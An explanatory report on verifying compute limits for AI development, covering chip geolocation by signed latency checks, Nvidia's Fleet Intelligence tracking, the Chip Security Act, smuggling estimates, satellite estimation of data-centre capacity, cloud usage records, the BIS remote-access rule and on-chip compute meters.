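A chip that can sign messages can also help show where it is. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip an unpredictable message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm which chip answered, and times the reply to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

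Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,500 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan. Showing that a chip is within 100 km would require a reply within one millisecond. Real cables take indirect routes and equipment adds delay, so the method is better at identifying a country or region than a building. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia's version could estimate the country in which a chip was running, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

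A fast reply is much better evidence than a slow one, because a chip near the landmark can reply slowly if the network is congested or its operator adds delay to hide its location. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that unusually fast private connections can make a distant chip seem closer if the estimate assumes ordinary network speeds. A limit based on the speed of light avoids that assumption but gives a larger circle of possible locations. The result also depends on the landmark being honest and the chip's key staying secret.

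The method only works for chips that are switched on and connected, so it can't track them through shipping or storage. A registry would at least show that a chip that never replies is unaccounted for. Researchers have built a basic version of the method for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. These costs are small compared with chip makers' profits.

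### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In May 2026, Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence, a tool for data-centre operators to monitor and optimise their chips (NVIDIA, 2026). The operator installs a program on its servers that sends telemetry (readings from each chip, such as temperature and power) to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The service can also show where the chips are.

Operators could at first choose whether to use the software. In November 2026 Nvidia made it a condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia seeking official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the software at all "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. These companies will have to use it to confirm the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits.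 Nvidia also plans to inspect sites after delivery.

The system covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Nvidia has not announced penalties for refusing to install it, and gave neither a timetable nor the exact method for checking location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Signed attestation works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but not on Hopper, so the evidence from millions of older chips depends more on the operator running the software honestly.

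The software can't switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong place. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs argued that a voluntary tool would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. The new requirement removes that choice for foreign neoclouds, provided Nvidia enforces it. It doesn't help if a buyer resells the chips before installing the software. Because the readings go to an American company, a Chinese verifier would have little reason to trust them.

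### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of detecting whether exported AI chips have gone to countries such as China. The bill does not specify the method, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. An attestation here is a company's own statement, which is much weaker evidence than a chip's signature.

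The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's own staff told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. Nvidia is now requiring its own tracking software abroad, which makes the industry's objection look weaker.

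Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, raises a better objection in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The March text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and describes on-site audits only as "periodic". An operator that knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare, so the probabilities in the sampling formula no longer hold. The department could fix this by requiring random checks at short notice.

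### How many chips have leaked

Public evidence of smuggling is mostly in dollar values, and dividing these by the server price per chip gives a rough chip count. That price is roughly $35,000 for Hopper and up to about $50,000 for Blackwell, judging by prices that Epoch AI collected.

Prosecutors in the replica-server case say an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to 50,000 to 71,000 chips. They allege that about $510 million worth, or 10,000 to 15,000 chips, went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. No court has yet confirmed these allegations. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. Eight such networks would account for at least 16,000 to 23,000 chips.

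The non-profit C4ADS examined trade records from 2022 to 2025 and identified only $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through the regional routes it studied. These figures differ hugely mostly because of the methods, not the size of the trade. Trade records show only what someone declared, while prosecutors choose large cases and can obtain private documents. None of these figures is an estimate of all smuggling, and Epoch AI doesn't explicitly model the number of chips smuggled into mainland China.

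C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. That could be 92,000 to 131,000 chips, but the figure covers purchases and doesn't show that any chips reached China. The US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list that June, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist of companies for which it normally refuses export licences.

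Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, saying its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba, the Chinese company whose Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions was also listed, called that listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported.

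Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in November 2026 that the company had studied Megaspeed's installations and "counted every one" of its chips there. Senator Elizabeth Warren called this a lie at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She cited reports that some of the chips had turned up in data centres in China. Huang testified that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

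Both accounts of the chips could be partly right. A count shows where chips were on the day, and they can be moved afterwards. In April 2026 the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre ended its contract, so any chips counted there would have to be counted again elsewhere. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in the result because it had supplied the chips. A regulator would want its own inspector to count them more than once.

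### Old chips and other makers

A registry that starts with new sales misses the chips already in use. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years, so a chip sold in late 2026 could still be running in 2032. Sales are growing so fast that these older chips will soon be a small share of the world's total. But their number falls only as they wear out, and a few thousand are enough for a large training run. A government could order owners to register their existing chips and compare the results with the makers' sales records. Chips that had already passed through several resellers would be the hardest to trace, and their owners would have the least reason to register them.

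Chips from other makers need a different data source. BIS has no sales filings for the Ascend chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. Epoch AI takes Huawei's volumes from outside analysts and assigns all the chips to Chinese customers as a group, because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad. That may be good enough for a national total, but it can't show how many Ascend chips a particular company owns. Cambricon, another Chinese maker, publishes the number of units it produces and sells across all its products, which gives a verifier slightly more information. A treaty between China and the United States would need both countries to register chips from all makers, and each would want to compare the other's list with factory output.

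### What 1,000 missing chips could do

At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 293 days. They would reach the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in 29 days, and the American threshold of 10^26 in eight years.

A thousand H100s are less than 0.01% of the world's stock in January 2026. If a registry listed 15 million chips and 1,000 were missing, a verifier would need about 45,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the missing chips. Checks focused on resellers, small cloud companies and countries with known smuggling routes would work much better. Sales estimates are too imprecise to detect a gap this small, because the error in Epoch AI's Blackwell count was 460 times as large.

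The chips allegedly diverted in the replica-server case would matter far more. If they were as fast as H100s and were installed in one cluster, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in three to four weeks and 10^26 in 200 to 290 days. A cluster that size would need a large building and at least 7 megawatts for the chips alone, which a verifier could look for from outside.

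## Estimating a data centre's capacity from outside

A data centre turns almost all of its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. An observer without access to the building can count that equipment, estimate how much power the computers inside could draw, and divide by the power each chip needs to get a rough chip count for the site. This method works much less well for finding undeclared sites.

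### From a satellite image to megawatts

Epoch AI publishes a database of AI data centres, and its *Methodology* explains how they are found and measured. The search usually begins with a text source, such as a company announcement, a news report or a social media post. When the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of Madison County, found freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. It finds other sites by accident.

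Analysts can distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which connects the site to the grid. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels each covering 30 cm or less of ground.

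American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their backup generators, which usually burn diesel and pollute the air. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup to power the whole site, so the generators' total capacity can indicate the site's, but full backup is becoming less common at the largest sites. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

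Epoch AI then estimates how much heat each cooling unit can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. The model's inputs are visible from above: the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. The next step is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must also remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow through the towers listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

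Few estimates are that close. Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Where Epoch AI had another value for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that value, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data, so errors on new data are probably larger. Another analysis found that estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

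Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't work for them.

The best protection against error is to use several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI used six, including reported power figures and its own models of cooling and chips. The resulting estimates of total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

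### From megawatts to chips

The number of chips follows from a division:

chips ≈ power available to computers ÷ power per chip, including its share of server and network

The rated power on a chip's data sheet understates the power a data centre needs per chip, because servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s in their servers draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, although the chip alone is rated at 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which brings the total to about 1.5 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists a Meta site with 58,300 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips and 129 MW, or 2.2 kilowatts per chip.

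Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, also known as xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its IT power at 946 MW. The table shows what that power would support if every chip were of one type, based on peak speeds for 8-bit arithmetic.

| Chip type | Power per chip | Chips | Peak speed of the site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.48 kW | 640,000 | 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 640,000 |
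| B300 | 2.2 kW | 430,000 | 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 1.08 million |

With B300s, the site would have a third fewer chips but about 70% more computing speed. Epoch AI thinks the site uses B300s and the slightly older B200s, and estimates its capacity at 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

The power figure is uncertain too. An error of a factor of 1.4 either way would put it between 676 and 1,324 MW. An observer who also didn't know which of the two chips the site used could only place its speed between 0.9 × 10^21 and 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

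Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects and data centres, estimates that Colossus 2 has roughly 550,000 chips, well above the 430,000 in the table. Part of the gap may come from the power per chip. A company filing quoted in Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* describes an expansion of at least 220,000 chips and more than 400 MW, which is about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 946 MW would support 520,000 chips. Both numbers in the filing are minimums, so the ratio is approximate.

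Epoch AI often has to infer the chip type from what the site's owner was buying about three months before the site opened, and this inference can be badly wrong. On 6 November 2026 it revised its estimate of the chips at Huawei's Wuhu site in China, replacing most of the supposed Ascend 910C chips with a mixture that included older Huawei chips and Nvidia's H20. The estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimated computing capacity fell by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. If Colossus 2 had as little computing capacity per megawatt as Wuhu, it would have about 255,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of the B300 figure.

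These errors hardly matter to a regulator asking whether a site could cross a compute threshold. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, a run that used all of Colossus 2 would pass the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 1.4 days with B300s or 2.3 days with H100s. The chip type matters much more to a verifier who wants to compare the total computation the site could have done with what its operator has declared.

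### Built, powered and in use

An estimate of capacity can refer to three amounts. Built capacity is what the site's buildings and equipment could support once everything is connected. Powered capacity is what could run today. Capacity in use is the power the chips are drawing.

| Capacity | Satellite image | Permit | Company statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | Shows buildings, cooling and substations | Shows what the operator planned | Often available, sometimes premature |
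| Powered | Shows finished cooling and power equipment | Limits the generators allowed | Sometimes available |
| In use | Ordinary images don't show it | Doesn't show it | Rarely available |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks sites by powered capacity. In November 2026, an Amazon site in New Carlisle used by Anthropic ranked first at about 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 ranked second. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW in early 2027, so an observer who used that planned figure would have overstated the site's November capacity by more than 60%.

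These figures can change quickly. Epoch AI's figure for Abilene rose from 421 to 824 MW in two updates four days apart. One update was a revision, and the other added new construction.

Three separate calculations for Colossus 2 in June 2026 agreed well. The chips and their servers needed at least 830 MW, the cooling could support about 850 MW, and the power supply could support about 900 MW. All three are estimates of what the equipment could do, so their agreement doesn't show how hard the chips were working.

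Images are useful for checking company statements and permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that parts of the foundations were still missing. The builder may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". At Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, permits covered 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35.

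Thermal images might help show whether a site is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses drones with thermal cameras to tell when a data centre has begun operating. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite with a thermal resolution of 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects heat from buildings to be visible at that resolution, but leaves the work to future research. A power meter inside a known site would measure its power use far more precisely.

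### How large could a hidden site be?

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on sites of about 100 MW or more that opened in 2024 or later, and most of the sites it tracks are in the United States. Most of the capacity missing from the database isn't deliberately hidden, so a verifier can't treat a site's absence as suspicious.

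Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, look at how the outward signs of a data centre fade as it gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

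Like Scher and colleagues, they expect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents to be detectable and smaller ones to be much harder to find. But they think nobody can rule out the existence of a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its operator is trying to hide it.

The 10,000 figure is based on a single study. Joshua Clymer's image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Besides finding known data centres, a search has to avoid false alarms. If software wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, scanning a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. The Amazon design without visible fans can hold tens of thousands of chips, so even a site above 10 MW may not look like a data centre.

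A limit stated in megawatts also allows more computation with each generation of chips. Ten megawatts supports about 6,700 H100s, or enough B300s to match about 11,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the B300s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three days and the European threshold of 10^25 in under four weeks. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find is therefore much larger than a treaty that strict could allow.

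### Other ways a site might give itself away

A data centre's electricity use is unusually steady day and night, so grid records can reveal one that is hard to recognise in overhead images. But cryptocurrency mines, large refrigeration plants and some factories have similar demand, so an AI site among them would be hard to pick out from its electricity use. In the United States alone, the government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. The verifier would also need the utility's cooperation to see the records.

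Grid records also miss sites that generate their own power. Colossus 2 had no utility power when Cleanview described it in 2026. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest proposed AI campuses are planned with their own off-grid supply. Gas turbines are visible from above and need permits, but a verifier has to check the right state's records. The turbines for Colossus 2 are across the state border in Mississippi, so a search of only Tennessee's permits would have missed them. A national government has more ways to power a site off the grid than a company does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that some military reactors produce as much electricity as 100,000 H100s need.

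Construction is the easiest stage to see, because most data centres take 18 to 30 months to build and the land changes throughout. Watching for construction doesn't help find chips installed in an existing building. Searching a whole country for finished sites with commercial images would be expensive. These images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so a single pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million, and images sharp enough to count fans can cost far more. A government with its own satellites would avoid most of that expense.

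Even in the United States, planning records are patchy. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that no downloadable public list of proposed data centres exists and that developers often hide behind holding companies, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. Local authorities differ in what they publish, and many countries publish less than the United States. In China, substations are often indoors, which hides one of the three features Epoch AI looks for.

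*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also using suppliers' records, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. Chip sales estimates give only a loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might still have no known owner after further tracing, roughly twice as many as Colossus 2 contains.

### Estimates of detection and the role of informants

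No one has measured the probability of detecting a deliberately hidden AI data centre. A related estimate from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2040*, is that a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before an agreement could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate, quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that the United States enforces the agreement competently.

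Commenters give the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and one says that this figure doesn't yet account for detection, which seems to conflict with the quoted definition. With B300s, that much capacity would need about 1.3 gigawatts, which is more than any site in Epoch AI's ranking can draw today. Spread across 10 MW sites, it would take about 130 of them. The chips available by the time of such an agreement would probably need less power. The project's team had differing intuitions about covert projects and describes its uncertainty as substantial.

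Combining methods improves the odds of finding a site if the methods fail for different reasons. In an invented example where satellites have a 30% chance of finding a particular site and informants independently have a 40% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%. Adding aircraft to satellites would help less than this formula suggests, because both observe only the outside of the building, and a rival state can refuse to let the aircraft into its airspace.

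Informants don't depend on what is visible from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists employees, contractors and local residents as possible sources and recommends legal protection for them. The nuclear precedent suggests informants could matter more than any sensor. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that the International Atomic Energy Agency finds suspect locations mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies and perhaps whistleblowers. The experts cited in that paper regard the tips as irreplaceable, even though the agency also has satellite images.

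Small sites are a problem for this method too, because they employ fewer people who could talk. Tips can also be wrong or planted, and an intelligence agency may not want to reveal how it knows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore pairs satellite images and open sources with inspections of suspect sites. Without a right to enter the building, a verifier can only estimate what is inside, even with a good tip and a clear photograph.

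## Recording how chips are used: cloud accounts and on-chip logs

A verifier can work out how much computation was possible from a count of an operator's chips or an estimate of its data centres' capacity. To find out how much took place, the verifier needs records of use. If the operator rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider has those records. If the operator owns its chips, the verifier has to rely on the operator's logs and on readings from the chips.

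### What a cloud provider already records

Cloud providers have to measure the computing time they rent out so that they can bill for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the data they collect for billing, fraud detection and improving their service: the type and number of chips allocated, the chip-hours, the layout of the network between the chips, the traffic on that network and the power draw. The network layout helps show whether the chips could have worked together on one large job. A provider can collect all of this without reading the customer's code or data.

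In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues proposed making cloud providers intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would keep records for regulators, check what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. Ansari reports that Heim and colleagues considered the record-keeping "highly feasible" because the data already exist, and that they also considered cutting off a customer highly feasible. They thought providers could not yet verify the details of a customer's work without looking at the customer's code or data.

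Avellar and Grunewald turn the record-keeping part of this proposal into an audit with four steps:

1. The provider gathers its allocation logs and billing records for each customer, along with any telemetry it has.
2. It calculates each customer's compute with the hardware formula. If it can't measure utilisation, it assumes a default value or infers the compute from power use.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed.
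4. Twice a year it reports the FLOP per customer to BIS or an accredited auditor, with the supporting records.

Avellar and Grunewald have a narrower purpose than Heim and colleagues. They imagine BIS letting a foreign cloud provider buy American chips on condition that it supplies no more than a set amount of compute to certain customers. This gives the provider a motive to lie, since it could lose its chip supply if it reports honestly. The provider also carries out all four steps itself, and the third step compares two sets of its own records.

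An auditor could check those books against a count of the provider's chips. A provider with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours to sell in a year, so its customers' totals cannot exceed that. If the totals are much lower, the provider should be able to explain the idle time. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's effectiveness as medium and say that nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

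### Setting a warning level

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. The choice of fraction matters because the provider doesn't know exactly how many operations each chip-hour represents.

Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a customer rents 4,096 H100s around the clock, which is 98,304 chip-hours a day. The provider assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, so it counts 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP for each chip-hour. The last column shows the true total if the customer is instead training in 8-bit arithmetic at 60% utilisation, which is three times as fast as the provider assumes.

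| Warning level | Chip-hours | Day reached | True total in the fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8 million | 18 | 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50% | 3.5 million | 36 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100% | 7.0 million | 71 | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

In the fast case, the customer crosses the threshold on day 24, so a warning at 50% comes too late, while one at 25% gives six days' notice. A lower warning level also causes more false alarms. A customer that spent 18 days answering users' questions on the same chips would also trigger the 25% warning, because the provider counts all chip-hours, whether or not they are used for training.

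The twice-yearly reports in Avellar and Grunewald's audit are too infrequent for this purpose. A run that began just after one report would cross the threshold on day 71 even at the assumed speed, more than three months before the next report. Providers would also have to share information, since a customer renting from several of them could stay below every warning level. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a shared platform like those that banks use to detect fraud.

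### The American rule on remote access

Until late 2026, American export controls mostly covered the chips, not renting them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, which became leading importers.

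In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule against such arrangements, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and also introduced the new licences for chip exports to Southeast Asia and Brazil. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027.

Its main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

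TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of 750. The score is the same in 8-bit arithmetic because the speed doubles when the number of bits halves.

A cloud provider outside the United States that uses these chips now has several things to do:

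- **Check ownership.** Chip suppliers must ask whether restricted companies are among a data centre's customers, and BIS expects them to keep records of the data centre's own checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.
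- **Look beyond the direct customer.** The limit includes access through an intermediary. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that it also covers customers who use the chips to train or supply models for restricted companies.
- **Add up linked sites.** Data centres that share resources and balance work between them count as one.
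- **Get a licence before changing use.** A provider needs one before it gives restricted companies access above the limit, even on chips it already has. Providers that were over the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.
- **Report exemptions.** Commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, need no licence, but providers must tell BIS when they rely on this exemption, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

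The rule limits computing capacity, not total computation, so renting 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds the limit but renting 750 for a year does not. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a customer just under the limit could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, slightly less than the European threshold. A provider can therefore comply without calculating a customer's FLOP.

Even so, the rule should produce better records of who uses the chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says operators may have to find out who their customers' customers are and how they use the capacity, though existing contracts may not allow this. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* links the rule to Nvidia's tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds. That tracking confirms where chips are but not who is renting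 them.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed the law needed to change. BIS now also maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since October 2023.

### Companies that own their data centres

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, both companies track the hours, because the developer doesn't want to be overcharged and the provider doesn't want to undercharge. A false total would require the two to collude or one to deceive the other.

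A developer that trains on its own chips has no invoices from a cloud provider for that work. Its scheduling software, which assigns chips to jobs, may log the same details a cloud provider would, but the developer keeps those logs itself and can edit them. Outsiders can check the logs only against the developer's chip purchases and electricity bills. The same problem applies to some cloud providers, such as Google, which rents out chips and also trains its own models on them.

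Most leading AI developers rent their chips, so cloud records could still cover much of the industry. For the rest, a verifier would want a record from the chip itself.

### What the chip's counters measure

Ansari, citing a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, data traffic and power. Engineers use these readings to find faults and speed up programs.

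| Reading | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Share of time in which at least one program was running | How much of the chip the program used |
| Instructions | Number and type of instructions the chip carried out | Which model they were for |
| Floating-point operations | Arithmetic performed | Whether it counts as training compute |
| Memory accesses | Reads from and writes to the chip's memory | How much arithmetic followed |
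| NVLink traffic | Data exchanged with nearby chips over Nvidia's fast links | What the data were |
| PCIe traffic | Data exchanged with the rest of the server | What the data were |
| Power, temperature and clock speed | The chip's physical state | Exactly how many operations it performed |

The load reading is the easiest to misread because it measures how much of the time a program is running on the chip. An H100 has more than 100 processing units, and a program counts as running even if it uses only one of them or mostly waits for data. A chip can therefore show 100% load all day while doing little arithmetic. If a verifier entered 100% as the utilisation in the hardware formula, the result would be two and a half times the computation of a training run at 40% utilisation.

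The operation counter is closer to what a verifier needs, but even an exact count would include work that the European Commission leaves out, such as safety tests and recomputation. Recomputing the whole forward pass would make the count a third too high. The count would also include ordinary inference, and it can't show which model the work was for.

### Signed firmware and tamper-evident hardware

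A reading passes from the chip to its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, and then through the operator's driver and monitoring program before it reaches the verifier. Whoever controls any of these steps can alter or withhold the reading. Ansari considers existing counters the weakest basis for a compute meter if the operator is dishonest, because they were designed for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware.

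Signed firmware protects the first step. The manufacturer signs the approved version, and the chip checks the signature when it starts. With attestation, the chip also signs a statement of which firmware it is running. If the approved firmware also signed each reading, together with the time and a fresh random number from the verifier, the operator could pass the reading on, but the verifier would notice if the operator changed it or sent an old one.

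The H100 has signed firmware and a secret key built in at the factory, although Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses signed attestation only on newer chips. The H100 also has a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields code and data even from the machine's owner. In principle, a developer could use one to prove facts about a training run without revealing the model. But Ansari reports that on AI chips these environments don't yet support jobs spread over several chips, and a large training run uses thousands.

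Signatures don't help if someone can extract the key or interfere with the circuits. An operator keeps the chips in its own building for years, so a verifier also needs protection against physical attack. Tamper-evident hardware shows if someone has opened it, like a seal on a container. Ansari argues, by analogy with nuclear inspections, that tamper evidence is the right standard because no chip can be completely tamper-proof. Inspectors could check the seals on a random sample of chips, as they would check serial numbers.

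### On-chip meters and FlexHEG

An on-chip compute meter would count operations in a way the operator can't alter. Ansari compares three designs.

The cheapest design adapts the counters that chips already have. One version adds a licence that sets a maximum count, and when the licence expires, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already does something similar by selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Ansari would use this design for domestic regulation, where providers have more reason to cooperate.

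A design by the researcher James Petrie spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that falls as the chip works and that a signed licence can top up. If the allowance runs out, the block shuts down an essential part of the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no enclosure protects them.

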